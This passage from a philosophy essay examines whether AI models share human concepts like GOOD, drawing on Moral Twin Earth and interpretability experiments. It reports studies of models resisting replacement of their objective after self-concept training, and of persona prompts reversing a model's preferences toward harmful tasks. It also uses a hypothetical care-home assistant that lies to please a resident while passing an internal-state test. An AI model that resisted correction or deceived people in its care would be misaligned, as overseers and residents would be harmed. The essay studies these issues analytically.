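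A similar experiment on RASH could compare how closely skin conditions resemble one another with how often people mention them together. Unlike a test of which words follow from which, it could provide evidence that the model's success depends on facts about skin.

### Models that see and act

Many current models also take images as input and act through tools, for example by running programs or searching the web. The dictionary and the octopus are no longer good comparisons for these models, which receive more than words. These models' states can also match more of a human concept's role. A model that can recognize a rash in a photograph and book an appointment has a state whose causes and effects are closer to those of our concept RASH.

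Images make less difference to the arguments about function. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's states refer to things in the world, because it learned only to match pictures with captions. In SayCan, a language model chooses actions for a robot, but nobody trained the model on whether those actions succeeded, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states refer to. Training a model on the results of its actions, however, can select states because they track the objects the robot has to handle. Images leave the argument from intentions largely unaffected, since a camera doesn't by itself give a model intentions.

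Researchers could test whether images and text give a model the same concept. They could record the model's state when it processes a photograph of a rash, insert that state while it processes a description of a patient with healthy skin, and check whether its output then includes a question about new medicines. If it did, and if the same state worked across many other questions, the model would have a link the octopus lacked between the word "rash" and how a rash looks. But a network that had the same weights by chance would also pass this test, so the result couldn't settle the dispute about Swampman.

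## Goal concepts such as "good"

A model's concept RASH mainly affects its statements to people. A goal concept, which a system uses to represent what it pursues, also affects what the system tries to bring about. Suppose a company builds an assistant to run a care home. The assistant gives every plan a score, which the engineers label "good", and carries out the plan with the highest score. The company wants to certify that this score expresses the human concept GOOD.

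The role of a goal concept has two parts: its application, which is what makes the system judge a plan to be good, and its effect on action, which is what that judgement makes the system do, such as carrying out the plan or arguing for it. An assistant could match people in one part but not the other, so the company needs to know which part matters for sharing GOOD.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published a thought experiment suggesting that the effect on action matters most. They were arguing against a theory that treats "good" much like "water". As Dowell (2014) explains in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, this theory holds that a moral word refers to the natural property that causally regulates its use, which is roughly the property whose presence leads people to apply the word.

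Moral Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth, and its people also use "good" to evaluate actions, people and institutions, but different properties regulate the word on the two planets. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes a version in which the property on Earth is maximizing net happiness, while people on Moral Twin Earth call an act good if they could will that everyone act in the same way.

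Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor. Someone from Earth says this would be good, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says it wouldn't. If "good" worked like "water", both could be right, because they would be talking about different properties, as Oscar and Twin Oscar talk about different liquids. Horgan and Timmons find it far more natural to say that the two disagree about morality, which means that "good" has the same meaning on both planets.

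Sinclair (2017) concludes in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* that the original Twin Earth is a reason to include a thinker's surroundings in the role of WATER, but Moral Twin Earth is a reason to leave them out of the role of GOOD. The speakers in the moral case seem to share the concept although different properties cause them to use it. Sinclair thinks they share a link from judging an act right to being motivated to do it.

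The speakers can't quite be duplicates from the skin in, as Sinclair describes them, because duplicates who heard the same description of the surgeon would give the same verdict. To disagree, they must differ in how they apply "good" and match only in its effect on action. If they still share GOOD, then matching in half of the role is enough for sharing it. This claim is stronger than the sufficiency thesis, which applies only when the whole role matches.

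### Is the intuition evidence?

Dowell argues that our intuitions about Moral Twin Earth carry no weight in a theory of what "good" means. English speakers can decide whether XYZ is water by using a word they already know, but to decide whether "good" means the same on both planets, they have to compare an English word with a word from an imaginary language they don't speak.

Competence in English doesn't seem to include a field linguist's ability to compare languages. The average child has learned about 60,000 words by the end of high school, many after a single encounter, and learns moral words early. A blind child may recognize water by taste and feel, and a sighted child who lives by the sea may recognize it by sight, yet the two can talk to each other about water. Dowell infers that learning a word requires only some fallible way of keeping track of what it applies to.

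Another reply accepts that the speakers disagree but denies that this requires a shared meaning. Plunkett and Sundell's *Disagreement and the Semantics* (2013) discusses R. M. Hare's older case of a missionary and the people he visits, who use their words for "good" to commend very different behaviour. Plunkett and Sundell argue that speakers in such cases may be disagreeing about how to use a word. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend their intuition against Jorn Sonderholm's separate attempt to debunk it.

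Dowell gives a good reason not to base a theory of meaning on this one intuition. But losing evidence that the speakers share a concept isn't evidence that their concepts differ. Their practical conflict also remains, because the visitor either dies or doesn't, whatever each of them means by "good".

### Can an effect on action determine reference?

In *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001), Ralph Wedgwood argues that a moral word's role in practical reasoning fixes both its meaning and what it stands for. According to Sinclair, the account rests on one rule for the concept BETTER, which is that accepting that x is a better thing to do than y commits a thinker to intending to do x rather than y, if they do either.

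Wedgwood then finds the reference much as we found the truth table for AND, by asking what would make the rule work. The rule should lead from correct judgements to correct intentions, and the intention should be correct only if the judgement is. This gives the following result:

"x is better than y" is true if and only if it is correct to prefer doing x and a mistake to prefer doing y.

If Wedgwood is right, speakers on both planets who follow this rule refer to the same relation, and at least one of them is wrong about the surgeon.

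Sinclair, building on an objection from Schroeter and Schroeter, replies that someone could follow the rule without being sensitive to anything in the world. An assistant that scored plans at random and always carried out the winner would get from "better" to action every time, but it would be strange to say that its scores were about what is really better. Wedgwood could exclude this assistant because his account also requires that a thinker have some grasp of the rule and that they rationally ought to follow it. But an interchange intervention can reveal only what a state causes, so it can't show whether a thinker ought to follow the rule.

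Sinclair concludes that moral concepts don't refer to properties in any substantial sense. Judging an act to be right is more like favouring it, and the two speakers disagree because they have opposed attitudes to the same act.

Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, considers whether two concepts could guide action in the same way but refer to different properties. Suppose we use OUGHT and another community uses OUGHT*, which guides their choices exactly as OUGHT guides ours. Perhaps a surgeon ought to spare a visitor but ought* to kill him. Both communities could be right about everything they believe and still act differently. We can't settle the matter by asking which concept people ought to use, because the other community can ask which one people ought* to use and reach the opposite answer.

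This could not happen if a concept's effect on action determined its reference, a view that *Quasi naturalism and the problem of alternative normative concepts* defends. Eklund questions this view. Prominent theories of reference for moral words also appeal to other factors, such as causes, and it is hard to see how a power to motivate could pick out a property. Even if it could, another community might live by a system of concepts with no straightforward counterparts among ours.

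### Sharing GOOD without sharing a goal

These views differ about reference, but on all of them two agents can match in the effect that "good" has on action and still pursue opposite things:

| What determines reference | Do the two agents refer to the same thing? | Why they act differently |
|---|---|---|
| The effect on action | Yes | At least one is mistaken |
| Nothing, because "good" expresses an attitude | Neither refers to a real property | They favour different acts |
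| Something besides the effect on action | Not necessarily | Each may be following a different truth |

In the third case, an agent could know a great deal and still be dangerous. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) argues that knowing the facts about the other community's properties would be as bad in practice as having false beliefs about our own.

A test of an assistant's internal states could miss the difference. Suppose that a resident of the care home has had a bad test result. An assistant can tell her the truth (plan 1) or tell her that all is well (plan 2). One assistant scores plans by how honest they are, and another by how much they will please her. A researcher compares both with this simple model:

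- G1 = the score of plan 1
- G2 = the score of plan 2
- A = [G1 > G2], where 1 means carrying out plan 1

The honest assistant has G1 = 9 and G2 = 2, so it tells the resident the truth. The pleasing assistant has G1 = 2 and G2 = 9, so it lies. The researcher takes G1 = 10 from a run in which plan 1 was to deliver good news and copies it into the pleasing assistant. Since 10 is more than 9, the assistant switches to plan 1, as the model predicts. Swaps in the honest assistant also succeed, and both assistants have an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00.

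If a state's effect on action is enough for two systems to share GOOD, the company could correctly certify that both assistants have the concept, but the resident's family would still not know which one lies. To find out, the researcher has to add a variable for what produces the score, such as whether the message is true. Changing that variable from "false" to "true" should raise the score in the honest assistant but leave it unchanged in the pleasing one.

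### Human welfare

The company could try to avoid these problems by giving the assistant a more descriptive goal, such as human welfare. Whether two systems share this concept depends more on what they apply it to than on how it affects their actions. A poisoner needs to know what harms people as much as a nurse does, and the two can share HUMAN WELFARE even though the poisoner is trying to reduce it. But if an assistant applied "human welfare" to the number of smiles its cameras recorded, it would have a different concept, however hard it worked to raise that number.

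HUMAN WELFARE is not purely descriptive, though, since judging that something harms a person usually counts against doing it. In *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, Gert (2006) treats "harm" and "benefit" as basic normative notions and argues that an extended version of the Moral Twin Earth argument doesn't work against theories that explain them in terms of people's responses. So the lesson about GOOD may not carry over to HUMAN WELFARE, even if both guide action.

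Sharing the concept HUMAN WELFARE can't require perfect agreement either. One person may think welfare consists of pleasure and another that it consists of getting what one wants, yet they seem to disagree about the same thing, as Dora and Eli disagree about gold. The company therefore has to decide how much disagreement in applying the concept to allow.

Models and people can differ measurably in how they apply a concept. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that a model rated prosocial human motives 0.53 points higher than people did and competitive motives 0.70 points lower. An assistant with this bias might misjudge which visitors meant to exploit a resident, even if it had the ordinary concept of exploitation.

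### Would agreement be enough?

The company might not care whether the assistant has the human concept, as long as it ranks plans as people would. In principle this is reasonable. Suppose the assistant's concept differed from HUMAN WELFARE only in situations it would never face. If the assistant also acted on the concept as intended, the residents would be no worse off. So the assistant doesn't need the human concept, and Moral Twin Earth suggests that having it would not be enough.

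It is hard to establish that the assistant agrees with people in every situation it may face. The CoinRun example showed that a finite set of tests can miss a difference between two goals. The problem is worse for an agent that searches for the best plan, because it may select the very plans on which it disagrees with people.

Suppose that the assistant agrees with people about 99.9% of plans. The other 0.1% are harmful, but it gives them its highest scores. If it compares n plans, drawn independently, and carries out the one with the highest score, the chance that it chooses a harmful plan is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

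| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The assistant's agreement with people is the same in every row. If the disputed plans had middling scores, the assistant would rarely choose them and the disagreement would do little damage. So a useful test would focus on plans the assistant would find and prefer, rather than typical ones. The assistant's own actions can also create new situations, for example by changing what the residents want.

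People also change their minds about welfare. A care home might once have kept residents in bed to prevent falls and later learned that this weakened them. An assistant that only reproduced the earlier verdicts would still keep residents in bed. Someone with the concept HUMAN WELFARE can use the new evidence to correct their beliefs about the same subject. This is an advantage of sharing the concept, but the company can test for it without settling what concepts are, by checking whether the assistant still agrees with people after they have learned something new and explained it.

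Agreement would therefore be enough if it covered the plans the assistant would find by searching, if it continued after correction, and if the assistant acted on its judgements in the right way. No list of test cases can establish all of this directly, but knowing which internal states produce the scores would help the company predict the assistant's judgements in untested cases.

### A preference vector

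Experiments on language models have made more progress with the effect on action. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for an internal score that represents how favourable a task is to the model. One of the researchers is Patrick Butlin, who made the argument about medical chatbots. They studied Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B as follows:

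1. Show the model two tasks at a time, from a pool of 6,000, and record which one it chooses to complete.
2. Give each task a number, its utility, so that the utilities fit the model's choices as closely as possible.
3. Find the direction in the model's activations that best predicts the utilities. If x is the list of activations at the end of the request, the predicted utility is w · x + b, where w is this direction and b is a constant.
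4. Add w to the activations for one task's words, subtract it from those for the other's, and see which task the model chooses.

Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector. In Gemma, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the tasks came from topics the researchers had left out of training. In the fourth step, as the researchers went from subtracting the vector from a task to adding it, the chance that Gemma chose that task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. The largest change was only 6% of the average size of the activations, and random vectors of the same size had no effect.

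The vector might only have represented what a task was about, so Gilg and colleagues also instructed the model to play an evil character. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same topics and supplied responses that carried out the tasks. In Gemma, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones under the usual Assistant character, but 1.15 higher under the evil character. A separate program that represented the content of the same conversations scored harmful tasks lower in both cases (by 3.23 and 1.01). This suggests that the vector tracks how favourable a task is to the current character.

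The two characters resemble the communities on Earth and Moral Twin Earth. Steering with the same vector controlled choices under all six other characters the researchers tested, moving the average chance of choosing a task from about 0.05 to about 0.95. So a single direction can affect action in much the same way in the Assistant and the evil character, even though it ranks harmful and harmless tasks in opposite orders for the two. A company that certified this direction as expressing GOOD because of its effect on the model's choices would have to certify it for both characters.

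Steering tested the effect on action. Changing the character provided evidence that application depends on the character, but did not test whether the model applies a human concept of good.

Steering is also a less exact test than an interchange intervention. It adds a chosen amount to a state instead of copying the value from another run, so it could produce states that never occur naturally and succeed spuriously. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) cautions that a successful intervention identifies a point of control but doesn't establish how much of a model's natural behaviour that point explains. Prediction doesn't guarantee control. In Qwen, the vector predicted the utilities of new tasks even better, with a correlation of 0.94, but steering with it had no comparable effect. Gilg and colleagues add that several independent directions track preferences, so they don't claim to have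 found the only one.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found a similar influence on choice in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and used its activations on those stories to find a vector for each emotion. Then they had it choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

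Adding the "blissful" vector to half of the activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly with how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences beforehand (r = 0.85).

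This study also suggests that the model applies emotion concepts in some of the ways people do. The main dimension along which the emotion vectors varied correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant 45 emotions are (r = 0.81). The vector for "terrified" also became more active in the model's later layers when a user reported feeling great after taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol instead of 1,000 mg. But a system could recognize that an overdose is frightening without having the goal of preventing one.

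### Does the model have a goal at all?

A score that controls choices may not be a desire. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models represent the world, but think that desires also require stable dispositions to act. They think the models' behaviour in games is some evidence of plans, but not decisive. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more confident, and argue that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

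There is also no agreed way to find out what an agent's goal is, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. The study tested a language model that had to reach a goal on a grid. The model's activations contained a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and its moves were broadly consistent with this map. This is evidence that the model represented where the goal was, but an agent can represent a location without wanting to reach it.

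If there is a goal, it may belong to a character rather than to the whole model. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that all the characters share one underlying set of preferences. In Qwen, a vector that predicted the Assistant's preferences did not predict those of a version the researchers trained to be a sadist, and vice versa.

Training can change what a model treats as its own. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five models on statements that identified "I" with the model's objective and contained no preferences or value judgements. When asked what a new deployment should keep, the models ranked their current objective first 46 percentage points more often than before training. They were also 8 points more likely to refuse to let someone replace it.

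A functionalist can set aside the word "desire" and ask which states control the system's choices and how stable they are. That is probably the more useful question for the care home, because a harmful plan is just as harmful even if the assistant doesn't want anything. But if a prompt can reverse which plans score highest, the company would have to test not only the usual Assistant character but also the others that residents, visitors or the assistant's own earlier messages might bring out.
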